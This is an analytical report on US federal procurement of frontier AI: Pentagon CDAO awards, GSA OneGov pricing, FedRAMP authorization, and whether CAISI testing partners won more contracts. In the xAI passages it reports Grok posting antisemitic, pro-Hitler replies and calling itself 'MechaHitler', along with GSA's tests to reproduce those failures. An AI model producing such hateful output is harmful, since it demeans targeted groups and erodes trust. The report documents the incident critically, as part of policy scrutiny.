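OpenAI's amendments are the best documented. On February 6, 2026, the company agreed to an expanded version numbered P00003. An amendment of February 27 let the military use OpenAI's services on its classified networks. It also provided for OpenAI engineers to work alongside government staff, including in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations. The government blacked out the entire text of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The released xAI and Google documents have no such section, but this may mean little because The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release those companies' agreements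 for classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign an equivalent amendment without certain limits on use, and the dispute led the Pentagon to bar the company.

There is also some doubt about which documents are final. The released text of P00003 asked for models with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon say that it was a draft and that the final agreement contained no such language. The Intercept had requested only signed, final documents, and its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that P00003 was final and then withdrew the confirmation. Clauses that appear in a single amendment are therefore less certain than the information-sharing and risk-forecasting clauses, which recur across the four companies' agreements.

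On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified systems. They were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection. In a letter that July, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had released almost no details of the terms.

### How the Pentagon chose the four companies

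The 2025 awards most likely came through an open call that CDAO ran on the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, its online catalogue of AI products. Under CDAO's *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area*, companies could submit five-minute video pitches from May 1, 2025, and CDAO would make awards on a rolling basis. Products already in the marketplace didn't need a new pitch. CDAO expected to award about $50 million through the call that fiscal year, across several contracts.

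The awards match this call in subject and timing, and the $8 million committed to the four companies is within the budget. The award records for OpenAI, Anthropic and AIQ Phase describe the agreements as "competed" through a "program solicitation", a term that would cover such a call. But neither the July announcement nor the award notices mention Tradewinds. CDAO said only that it had used its "organic acquisition authority", meaning its own power to make awards.

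If the awards did come through Tradewinds, other companies could have applied. CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Announcement* (2025) opens the marketplace to US-based companies of any size. That version of the rules took effect in September 2025, so details may have differed in the spring. A panel of experts assesses each video, and a government official decides whether the product is "awardable". Pentagon offices can then negotiate a deal for any awardable product without holding another competition. By September 2026, 1,559 of 4,509 submitted products had been judged awardable, according to Tradewinds.

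"Competed" may therefore mean only that each product passed an assessment that about a third of submissions pass. Officials may not have compared OpenAI with Anthropic, or either of them with a company that lost. The award records give the number of bidders as "not applicable", and CDAO hasn't published a list of applicants, so outsiders can't tell whether any other maker of frontier models applied.

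The published criteria don't mention CAISI. Under the September rules, each video had to cover the problem, how the product would help the military, how it improved on existing technology and how the company made money. The frontier AI call did invite pitches for guardrails, tests and risk-management tools, but as products to buy. It also said that CDAO might prefer companies whose products already ran on government networks or had equivalent security approval. This could help applicants with experience as government suppliers, including Anthropic, which dates its first federal deployments to more than a year before the award.

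xAI's selection raises particular questions. A former Pentagon contracting official said that the xAI contract "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months, according to Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025). Warren asked the Pentagon whether officials had discussed the contract with Elon Musk while Musk was working for the government. The remark comes from one unnamed person, at second hand, in a critic's press release, and it doesn't show that Musk influenced the decision. If it is accurate, though, officials added xAI late to a group they had already been considering, and they did so without any published record of government testing.

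In its announcement, CDAO mentioned safety only in passing. It praised frontier companies for leading the development of advanced models and for working on AI's "potential benefits and risks", and it emphasized access to their technical talent. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the ceiling reflected the department's trust in OpenAI to bring frontier AI into critical settings responsibly. This was the seller's interpretation, and Mulligan did not say what had earned that trust.

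That summer, a reporter asked CDAO whether and how it had checked that the models were safe before making the awards. A defense official replied that the department would assess risks during the prototype work, and declined to say more, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The official's reply, as reported, didn't mention CAISI, although the question was a good opportunity to do so. In the reply the article reports from Anthropic, the company cited its own safety testing, an international certificate for managing AI, and public leaderboards, but not the government's tests of Claude.

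Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's previous AI office, told DefenseScoop that officials should simply have said they would work with the companies on testing. Khlaaf argued that a proper evaluation usually takes much longer than these awards did. If so, CAISI's earlier work could have saved time, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the official didn't suggest the buyers had used it.

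The contract documents haven't shown whether CAISI testing influenced the choice of companies. The Intercept reports no page that gives testing as a reason for choosing any of them. This is only weak evidence that testing played no part, because the documents are partly redacted and agreements mostly set out what each side must do. The reasons are more likely to appear in a selection memo or in the written approval that the law requires for an agreement of this size, and The Intercept describes neither.

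## How civilian agencies buy AI: GSA deals and FedRAMP authorization

Civilian agencies buy AI differently from the Pentagon, and their process leaves a fuller public record. The Pentagon hired companies to develop prototypes, whereas an agency such as the Agriculture Department usually wants a finished chatbot for its staff. GSA lists the product in its catalogue and negotiates a price for the whole government. FedRAMP reviews the security of the online service. The agency then decides whether to order the product and what its staff may do with it. These steps can happen out of order. In August 2025, GSA offered agencies ChatGPT and Claude for $1 before OpenAI or Anthropic had its own FedRAMP authorization.

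### A place in the catalogue

The catalogue, the Multiple Award Schedule, is a large set of standing contracts in which GSA has already agreed on prices and terms with suppliers. An agency can order a listed product under the standing contract, which is much quicker than writing a new one. A company can also sell through a reseller that has a schedule contract. OpenAI (2026) told agencies they could buy from it directly or through its reseller, Carahsoft.

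GSA added Google's Gemini to the schedule on August 5, 2025, the same day as Claude and ChatGPT from the two testing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. In its announcement, GSA said it was looking for models that prioritized truthfulness, accuracy and transparency and were free from "ideological bias". The announcement did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or CAISI.

Agencies must still compare suppliers when they buy through a listing. According to GSA's *OneGov IT*, a guide for buyers and sellers, they must follow the ordering rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, collect quotes, and record that suppliers had a fair opportunity to compete.

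### The nearly free offers of 2025

OneGov is GSA's program of government-wide deals made directly with technology companies. Agencies used to negotiate separately for the same software, and some paid much more than others. Under OneGov, GSA bargains once and every agency can order at the resulting price. In August and September 2025 it announced these deals for leading American models:

| Company | What agencies could get | Price | End of the offer |
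|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise for a year, 60 days' unlimited use of advanced models, and training | $1 per agency | September 30, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government for up to a year, with technical help | $1 per agency | End of October 2026, after an extension |
| Google | Gemini for Government, with search, image and video generation, and AI agents | $0.47 per agency | February 28, 2027, after two extensions |
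| Meta | Llama models, which anyone can download free | None | None announced |
| xAI | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, with engineers to help install them | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |

GSA opened Anthropic's offer to all three branches of government, but Congress and the courts had to approve it for themselves and buy through their own contracts. GSA originally described Google's offer as valid through 2026, but by September 2026 it was due to expire at the end of that month. Google extended it to mid-November and then to February 2027, as Will reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

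Llama was already free, so Meta had no price to discount. GSA (2025) said its role was to verify that the models met federal requirements, which saved each agency from doing so itself. Agencies can run Llama on their own computers and keep full control of their data.

The prices were so low that these deals were closer to free trials than to sales. On the terms GSA announced, an agency with 50,000 employees would have paid OpenAI $1 for the year. GSA later listed the price as $1 per user, which would have made the bill $50,000. By comparison, the same agency would owe $9 million a year at $15 per user per month, a license fee that OpenAI waived for government users in 2026.

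Both sides expected the trials to lead to bigger commitments. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's buying arm, wanted short first terms while agencies got to know the tools, according to FedScoop's *The government wants to fast-track security reviews for AI companies*. An OpenAI spokesperson said that after a year agencies would have to pay or lose access. The low prices may also have made some agencies dependent on their first supplier.

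It is hard to tell from the 2025 deals whether testing helped any company. When xAI signed on September 25, GSA (2025) described Grok as the last frontier model to join its range. By GSA's account, then, every maker of a frontier model got a deal within about seven weeks of the August listing, whether or not it had a testing agreement. Agencies also had little reason to choose between models on price, since the most expensive cost a dollar.

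Other suppliers made similar offers. GSA's list included a free first year of Microsoft's Copilot and a $0.25 deal with the AI search company Perplexity that runs until April 30, 2027.

### Paying by use in 2026

Real prices began to replace the trial offers in September 2026, when GSA announced a new agreement with OpenAI that runs from October 1, 2026 to the end of 2028. Agencies pay half the usual price for *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. There is no access fee or minimum order, so an agency pays nothing if nobody there uses ChatGPT.

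The agreement also covers Congress, the courts, and state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI said that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT and that the deal would extend access to about 23 million people (Will, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, 2026). Agencies can also get some access to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity platform, at half price.

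Anthropic followed on October 27 with a 40% discount on tokens and no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). GSA had removed the company from its offerings earlier in the year, during the dispute with the Pentagon. The 40% discount may be as good a deal as OpenAI's 50%, because the two companies start from different prices and their models may use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Google has kept its flat $0.47 price for now.

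Paying by use is fairer to light users but makes budgeting harder. Wilkinson cites the research firm Gartner, which warns that customers struggle to predict their bills because suppliers don't clearly explain how they count and charge for tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, points out that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the cost.

The new deals are better evidence of who has won government business than the old ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic now earn money from OneGov only when government employees use their products. The million people with access to ChatGPT are potential users, and GSA has not published how much any agency spends on it.

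The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring and benefits, has not settled on a single AI supplier. More than 70% of its staff use large language models, and the agency maintains access to four AI tools, according to Jamison (2026), in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*.

GSA says its AI deals have saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, which works out to about $400 per employee. When it announced the OpenAI agreement, GSA did not explain how it calculated the savings. If it counted the difference between the usual price and the $1 price, much of the total is money that agencies might never have spent.

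Companies much smaller than OpenAI have also made OneGov deals. In July 2026 GSA announced discounts of up to 80% from CORAS, whose AI agent turns plain-language requests into finished documents. In October a Maryland firm called (US)AI became the first small business with a direct OneGov contract, as Konkel reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (2026). The firm, which is unrelated to GSA's own AI platform, USAi, offers discounts on software licenses and pilot projects until September 30, 2028. Neither CORAS nor (US)AI competes with OpenAI or Google to build frontier models, so their deals don't show how a new maker of such models would fare.

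### FedRAMP's levels and the 20x route

A OneGov price is of limited use to an agency if its security officials won't let staff put government information into the product. FedRAMP exists to make it easier for those officials to decide whether to allow this.

FedRAMP's traditional levels are Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm would follow if someone stole or altered the service's data, or if the service stopped working. Low is for limited harm, Moderate for serious harm, and High for severe or catastrophic harm, as with some law enforcement and emergency systems. All three are for unclassified information.

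A service's FedRAMP impact level depends on how sensitive its data is, not how capable its model is, so the same model could run in one service at Low and in another at High.

FedRAMP is changing the names of its levels and now uses classes. Class B is roughly equivalent to Low, C to Moderate and D to High, and Class A is a new entry level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*).

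GSA announced a faster route to authorization, "FedRAMP 20x", in March 2025. Companies supply evidence on a set of "Key Security Indicators", and software checks much of it automatically, whereas the older process had companies write long descriptions of their security measures. For example, a company that might once have written a paragraph explaining that its administrators log in with a second form of identification could now connect a tool that checks every administrator's account and reports any that lack one.

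GSA said this would cut the process from months to a few weeks, but the new route itself took longer to open. FedRAMP issued the first Class A certification more than 17 months after announcing 20x, and had issued seven by early November 2026. Perplexity had just received the first Class C certification under the final rules, while OpenAI and Google had certifications from the pilot phase.

The reliability of a FedRAMP authorization also depends on the outside assessors who check companies' security claims, and the companies pay those assessors. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, calls this a conflict of interest and notes that FedRAMP was an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. Automated checks could reduce the effect of this conflict of interest, because an assessor has less room to be generous about a measurement than about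 a written description.

### How chatbots got priority

On August 12, 2025, the federal CIO Council, a group of agencies' chief information officers, asked FedRAMP to give priority to chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. Six days later FedRAMP (2025) published five criteria, and a service had to meet all of them:

- It has the features that large organizations expect, such as single sign-on and controls on what each user can do.
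- It keeps each customer's data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five of the largest federal agencies want it, or the CIO Council has specifically recommended it.
- Agencies can buy it through the Multiple Award Schedule.
- It can meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of acceptance.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. FedRAMP said the service met the demand test on two grounds: the CIO Council had recommended it, and more than five large agencies had expressed interest. Companies on the list got extra help from FedRAMP before and after authorization and could submit their evidence outside the normal window. GSA acknowledged that the focus on AI would delay some of FedRAMP's other projects.

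A company that already supplies the government can meet most of these criteria more easily. It probably has a schedule listing, or a reseller with one. Agencies that use its product can confirm that there is demand for it, and their chief information officers sit on the council that makes recommendations. Its staff have dealt with federal security reviews, which helps with a two-month deadline.

Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary company from earlier, has built a better chatbot than OpenAI's but has no federal customers. To get priority from FedRAMP, it needs five large agencies to say they want the product. Agency staff can't enter federal information until the product is authorized, so they can try it only on invented or public material, and they may not bother. ChatGPT had a much easier start. It joined the GSA schedule on August 5, GSA offered it to every agency for $1 within days, and FedRAMP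 prioritized it for authorization the same month.

Larkmoor could still ask the CIO Council for a recommendation, persuade a single agency to authorize its product, or sell its model through a cloud service that already has an authorization. FedRAMP also had good reason to ask about demand, since there is little point in speeding up authorization for a product that no agency wants.

The criteria therefore favor established suppliers, but they don't reward companies for cooperating with CAISI on safety testing. Google could meet the schedule requirement as easily as OpenAI could. Perplexity reached Class C without a published testing agreement, which supports this only weakly. Its government product lets users choose among several leading models alongside its search tools, so CAISI would have less reason to test Perplexity than the companies that built those models.

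### Whose authorization is it?

When a company advertises an AI product as ready for FedRAMP High, it may mean that its own service is authorized or that the model runs inside an already authorized cloud service, such as Amazon's or Google's. An agency can get secure access either way, but in the second case the AI company depends on the cloud provider, and the AI company can sell most easily to the provider's existing government customers.

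In August 2025, OpenAI had no FedRAMP authorization of its own. FedScoop described OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that month as still somewhat dependent on cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI planned to complete a 20x Low authorization by early November. On April 27, 2026, about eight months after FedRAMP gave it priority, OpenAI announced a 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, which lets agencies build OpenAI's models into their own software.

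Google had a head start on FedRAMP authorization because it is its own cloud provider. Its cloud products already had High authorization when it made its OneGov deal in August 2025. By November 2026, Gemini for Government also had a pilot 20x certification at Class B, which is close to the old Low level.

In August 2025 GSA said that Claude for Government "supports FedRAMP High workloads", and in the same month FedScoop reported that Anthropic had no independent authorization. Both statements can be true, because Claude could run in an environment that another company had gotten authorized. Anthropic directed agencies that wanted its API to Google Cloud and to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. In November 2026 an Anthropic product was among nearly 100 that had started the 20x process but not finished it.

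xAI also lacked its own authorization in August 2025. Its OneGov deal the next month included an "upgrade path" to subscriptions "aligned" with FedRAMP and with the Pentagon's equivalent security levels. A service can follow FedRAMP's requirements without having passed its review, so this was a promise about a future product. Will's survey of 20x certifications in November 2026 doesn't include one for xAI, though it wasn't a complete list.

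Anthropic and OpenAI both had testing partnerships, but these weren't enough to put the two companies on the same schedule for security review. Anthropic was still working toward a 20x certification more than six months after OpenAI got its Moderate authorization. Anthropic may have felt less urgency because it could already reach agencies through Amazon and Google, and its dispute with the Pentagon may have slowed it down.

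### The agency's own decision

In the last step, the agency decides to accept the risk, and a senior official, usually the chief information officer, records that decision by signing an *authorization to operate*. When OpenAI announced its Moderate authorization, it said use of its products was subject to each agency's policies and decisions.

Agencies don't have to wait for FedRAMP authorization. In August 2025, GSA appeared to be working on its own authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise, and according to OpenAI, GSA was open to sharing the authorization letter and supporting evidence with other agencies. Those agencies could then rely on GSA's work while OpenAI went through the longer FedRAMP review. This is another advantage for an early supplier, because the second agency has much less to check than the first.

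GSA also built a way around much of the process, a free platform called USAi that launched in August 2025. Federal employees could use it to chat with different companies' models, write code and summarize documents. Agencies could compare the models before deciding what to buy, and dashboards showed managers how their staff were using them. By late September the platform included models from all the companies with OneGov AI deals except xAI, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

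USAi is no longer free, and agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of whatever they use (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, argued that it is still worth the money because GSA handles the purchasing and testing. He said an agency can avoid a months-long authorization process and start work at once (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*).

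USAi could make it easier for agencies to change suppliers, since they can try several models on one platform without a new contract for each. But it gives GSA more influence over which models agencies see. A company that GSA leaves off the platform must persuade agencies one at a time.

### What GSA's evaluations measured

No published rule requires a dangerous-capability test for FedRAMP authorization, a place on FedRAMP's AI priority list, a GSA schedule listing or a OneGov deal. An agency could ask for such a test before signing its own authorization, but the government-wide process doesn't require it to.

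GSA evaluates models itself. It has an AI safety team and a process for approving "families" of models, which includes red-teaming to see how they perform at different tasks. Unlike CAISI, GSA mainly tests whether a chatbot is accurate, unbiased and suitable for office work, so a model could pass its tests and do badly on CAISI's. Approving whole families makes sense for office software, but it could overlook that a new model can be far more dangerous than an older one with the same name. CAISI has a separate agreement with GSA that could bring their testing closer together.

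The same priorities appear in a contract clause that GSA proposed in June 2026. Companies objected that its "unbiased AI principles" were vague and that its rules could make them responsible for models they didn't build, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Nvidia warned that the clause would shut out models that anyone can download, because their publishers may have no relationship with the government and couldn't meet the clause's terms. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the proposal. The dispute was about bias, data and responsibility. Will reports no objection to dangerous-capability tests, which suggests that GSA didn't propose them, since the companies would have had good reason to discuss them.

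Another reason models such as Llama may not undergo government safety testing is that they are open. White House officials said in August 2026 that the government would review only closed models for security risks, though they left open changing this as the technology advances. An agency could therefore use Llama under OneGov without any federal tester having examined how it might help an attacker.

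GSA's best-documented evaluation is of Grok. xAI representatives met GSA officials on June 4, 2025, and xAI was reportedly due to get a deal like OpenAI's. Then Grok began posting antisemitic and pro-Hitler replies on the social network X, and the plan fell through, according to *Wired* reporting cited by FedScoop. More than 30 advocacy groups later wrote to the White House budget office, arguing that using Grok would contradict the administration's policy against ideological bias in AI.

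GSA's safety team, with help from the agency's data scientists, tried to reproduce the failures in Grok 3 and Grok 4. It also looked for their cause and for systematic bias. The office of GSA's chief data officer reviewed the results and decided that Grok 4 was acceptable within the team's guidelines. xAI got its deal in late September. This account comes from an unnamed GSA official, and FedScoop reports no scores, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests were.

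xAI's deal is the clearest sign in civilian buying that concern about a model's behavior can delay a deal and that a government test can help clear the way for one. Politics may explain some of the delay, since Musk had fallen out with Trump that summer. But GSA ran the tests itself, to check for bias, and xAI got the deal more than seven months before it had a published testing agreement with CAISI.

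## Whether testing partners won more business than other companies

Anthropic and OpenAI were the only frontier developers with published testing agreements in mid-2025, and both won Pentagon awards that summer. The first premise, that companies that let the government test their models later won government business, is therefore true as stated. But it matters only if they did better than companies that had signed no such agreement.

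### Seven companies compared

The table lists the four winners and three other American companies that develop AI models and do business with the government. "Pentagon award" means one of the four CDAO prototype agreements. The FedRAMP column covers only a company's own authorized services, not those of a cloud provider that hosts its models.

| Company | First published US testing agreement | 2025 Pentagon award | OneGov deal | FedRAMP authorization |
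|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 29, 2024 | July 14, 2025 | August 2025 | None of its own by November 2026 |
| OpenAI | August 29, 2024 | June 16, 2025 | August 2025 | April 27, 2026 |
| Google | May 5, 2026 | July 14, 2025 | August 2025 | Before August 2025 |
| xAI | May 5, 2026 | July 14, 2025 | September 25, 2025 | None announced by November 2026 |
| Microsoft | May 5, 2026 | None | By September 2025 | Before August 2025 |
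| Meta | None by June 23, 2026 | None | September 2025 | None announced; agencies can run Llama themselves |
| Amazon | None announced | None | By September 2025 | Before August 2025 |

Meta was the only major American developer without a testing agreement in June 2026, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). The Trump administration was pressing it to accept one, and Meta said it hoped to sign soon. Reuters evidently wasn't counting Amazon, which doesn't appear in either of NIST's announcements. The OneGov dates for Microsoft and Amazon refer to cloud service discounts that GSA had negotiated by the time it cleared Llama, according to *Meta’s (META) Llama AI Cleared for U.S. Govt Use*.

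The testing column leaves out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, because the accord doesn't give the government access to anyone's models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary promise of internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the executives agreed to it (Stan, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026). Signing the accord therefore doesn't reliably show which companies let the government test their models, since Microsoft had agreed to testing almost five months earlier.

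All seven companies got a OneGov deal, so that column can't show any benefit from testing. The FedRAMP column slightly favors the companies without agreements. In July 2025, neither testing partner had an authorization of its own, while three of the other five did, and all three were cloud providers.

The partners did better than the other companies only in the Pentagon column, where both won an award, compared with two of the other five. But their agreements had no higher ceilings or initial commitments than Google's and xAI's. The only visible advantage among the four awards was that OpenAI's came four weeks before the others.

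The testing partners were far behind in total government sales. Hays (2024), in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*, put Amazon's government contracts at tens of billions of dollars. Most of that money pays for computing rather than AI models, so total sales aren't a fair test of whether testing partners won more business. But the claim can only be true of some narrower kind of business, such as deals to develop new uses for frontier models.

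It also isn't clear that the testing came first. Anthropic says its first federal deployments came more than a year before its Pentagon award. That was before its agreement with the institute, though perhaps not before the nuclear testing that began in April 2024. According to Hays, by November 2024 parts of the military and several intelligence groups were trying out models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral. The last three had no published American testing agreement.

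### What chance alone would produce

If the Pentagon had picked four of these seven companies at random, Anthropic would have had a 4/7 chance of being picked. If it was, OpenAI would have had a 3/6 chance of getting one of the three remaining places. The chance of picking both, as the Pentagon did, would therefore have been 2/7, or about 29%, so the result is weak evidence that testing helped.

Only two of the seven companies were partners, and both won, which was the best possible result for the partners. Even so, a comparison of so few companies could not have provided convincing support for the premise, whatever the Pentagon did.

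The answer changes with the number of names in the hat:

- With five companies (the four winners and Meta), both partners would win 60% of the time.
- With fifteen, the chance is 4/15 × 3/14, or about 6%.
- With sixteen it is exactly 5%, the level at which many researchers start to call a result statistically significant.

Who counts as a candidate matters a great deal, and there are reasonable arguments for both a small pool and a large one. CDAO said it was hiring companies that lead the development of the most advanced models, which suggests a pool of five to seven. But if the awards came through the Tradewinds call, any American company could probably have applied, and a pool of fifteen may be too small. Most of those applicants would have had no frontier model and little hope of an award, though, so including them makes the partners' success look more surprising than it was.

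Even the serious contenders didn't have equal chances. If OpenAI and Anthropic were each 90% likely to win because of the quality of their models, both would win about 81% of the time even if testing had no effect.

The result also depends on which companies count as partners. If Scale AI is counted as an eighth candidate and a third partner because of its research agreement with the institute, then two of the three partners won, and at least two would win by chance half the time.

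Some companies may also have had unannounced agreements. If Google, Microsoft and xAI all had them in July 2025, then five of the seven companies were partners and every award went to a partner. That would happen by chance one time in seven, which supports the premise better but is still not strong evidence. Such agreements are also unlikely, because MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the partnerships that preceded the May 2026 agreements as the 2024 ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson told Axios, for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, that those two partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda.

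With so few companies, the details of each case are more informative than the arithmetic.

### xAI: an award before any testing agreement

OpenAI signed its testing agreement 291 days before its Pentagon award. xAI's agreement became public 295 days *after* its own.

The Pentagon had been planning the awards for months before it considered xAI, according to NBC News' *Musk's xAI was a late addition to the Pentagon’s set*. Glenn Parham, a technical lead for generative AI at CDAO who had helped negotiate its deals, told NBC that work began in October 2024. It focused on more established companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Parham took a government buyout in March 2025 and said that until then nobody had held "a single discussion" with xAI. Senator Warren later quoted him, without naming him, as saying that the contract "came out of nowhere". His account is first-hand but covers the planning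 only up to March, and NBC couldn't find out what changed afterwards.

xAI therefore went from no known contact to an award in about four months. The last week was a bad one for the company. After an update on July 7, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in some of its replies, according to AFP's *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot* (2025). Grok still appeared to be calling itself "MechaHitler" on the afternoon of July 14, the day CDAO announced the award, according to Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at ‘Grok for Government’*. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, told NBC that Grok was probably the least safe of the leading systems, and pointed out that xAI had not released the safety reports that were standard among leading developers.

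Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, called xAI's contract "wrong" and "dangerous" and demanded an explanation. CDAO didn't answer NBC's written questions about why it had chosen the company, but the Pentagon commented on the antisemitic posts. It said that several frontier models had produced "questionable outputs" and that the risks, which it would manage during the prototype work, were no reason to exclude the technology.

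The Pentagon's description of frontier companies included work on the risks of AI as well as the benefits, but officials were evidently willing to apply it loosely. A very public failure the week before didn't rule a company out, so the lack of a CAISI agreement was unlikely to.

The Pentagon didn't require companies to finish security reviews before the award either. Parham said that Anthropic and OpenAI had each spent over a year getting government authorization for their software, and that xAI hadn't done so by March. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had its own FedRAMP authorization that summer, so Parham presumably meant other approvals. The Pentagon replied that each company would have to get its models authorized for whichever government networks it worked on, so xAI could win the award first and complete the reviews later.

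Elon Musk's political connections are an obvious possible explanation. Musk had led DOGE, the cost-cutting effort, and Reuters reported in May 2025 that DOGE staff had spent months urging agencies to adopt Grok, although it lacked the standard approval, according to The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk’s xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*. Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, said this made it look as if DOGE was pressing agencies to enrich Musk. Mathews reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (2025) that Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, had also gone to work for xAI. Senator Warren's office said in September that she had asked whether the award had gone through a "DOGE review".

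But by July, Musk and Trump had fallen out. Trump had threatened in June to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies, so an award to xAI the next month would be an odd political favor. The threat and the award are compatible if officials had already chosen xAI before the quarrel. By mid-June, CDAO was promising more partnerships "in the coming weeks", so its list may have been nearly complete. No public document shows that Musk or DOGE influenced the choice.

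There are also ordinary reasons to include xAI. Grok scored well on some difficult benchmarks. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told NBC that the department benefits from working with as many organizations as possible. With a fourth supplier, officials could compare another model on the same tasks for an initial commitment of only $2 million. Sacra's *xAI Gains Pentagon Inclusion Signal* similarly describes the Pentagon as admitting xAI to a group rather than picking it over OpenAI or Google.

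xAI got into the civilian market without an agreement as well. On the day of its Pentagon award, it announced that every federal agency could buy its products through GSA's schedule, three weeks before GSA announced the addition of Claude and ChatGPT. GSA told *Fortune* that it welcomed all American companies that abide by its terms and conditions.

The Pentagon then gave Grok access to classified systems while xAI still had no published testing agreement. Several agencies, including the NSA, had reportedly raised concerns about Grok, according to *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. The letter went out on March 16, 2026, seven weeks before CAISI announced its agreement with xAI.

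xAI's case shows that a company didn't need a testing agreement to win an award or even to reach classified systems. It doesn't show that testing was worthless to everyone else. A company whose owner had recently worked in the White House might be able to skip a step that would help a less well-connected rival. But if so, testing was only one way of gaining officials' confidence, and the account that treats it as *the* way in is wrong.

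### Google: an established supplier

Google's existing government work and its range of products are enough to explain its award. It was already a government supplier, its cloud services had FedRAMP High authorization, and the military had been trying out its Gemini models since at least November 2024. It could also offer products and services that OpenAI and Anthropic largely had to get from cloud partners. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* reports that, under the award, Google would supply its own chips for training models, software for building AI agents, and data centers in the contiguous United States.

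When Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage, and its chief executive promised that Google wouldn't develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon therefore had more reason to wonder whether Google would remain a willing supplier than whether it could pass a security review, and a CAISI agreement wouldn't have done much to reassure the Pentagon about Google's willingness.

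A testing agreement might help a company win contracts by giving officials some reason to trust it. If so, the benefit might be limited to young companies, which have little other evidence to offer, while Google had years of contracts and security reviews. The awards are consistent with this, since both early partners were startups, but they don't confirm it, because xAI was younger than either and won an award without an agreement.

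Comparing Google with Microsoft removes some of these complications. Both were large, established suppliers with authorized cloud services, and both announced their first testing agreements on May 5, 2026. Google won a CDAO award in 2025 and Microsoft didn't, so something other than testing must explain the difference. The most likely reason is that Google made its own leading model. Microsoft mainly offered the Pentagon access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and the Pentagon could get those models directly from OpenAI.

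### What else could explain the awards

Having a leading model of their own to sell separates the winners from the other companies better than testing does. All four winners had one. Of the other three, Microsoft and Amazon were better known for hosting OpenAI's and Anthropic's models than for their own, and Meta gave Llama away. But with only seven companies, it is easy to find a trait the winners share after seeing the results, so this pattern is weak evidence.

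Model quality could also explain why CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but it doesn't explain when companies signed testing agreements. Google was making some of the world's best models in August 2024 but didn't sign one until 2026.

Cloud contracts help explain how two startups, OpenAI and Anthropic, became serious candidates. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and Amazon was Anthropic's largest backer. In 2024 the Pentagon approved Azure for running OpenAI's models on less sensitive defense information, after Microsoft had spent years investing in specialized infrastructure. In explaining why the early planning focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, NBC mentioned their long-term cloud deals and established relationships with the military, but not CAISI. Cloud contracts don't explain the testing agreements, though. The big cloud companies were slower to sign than the startups,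 and Amazon has announced no agreement.

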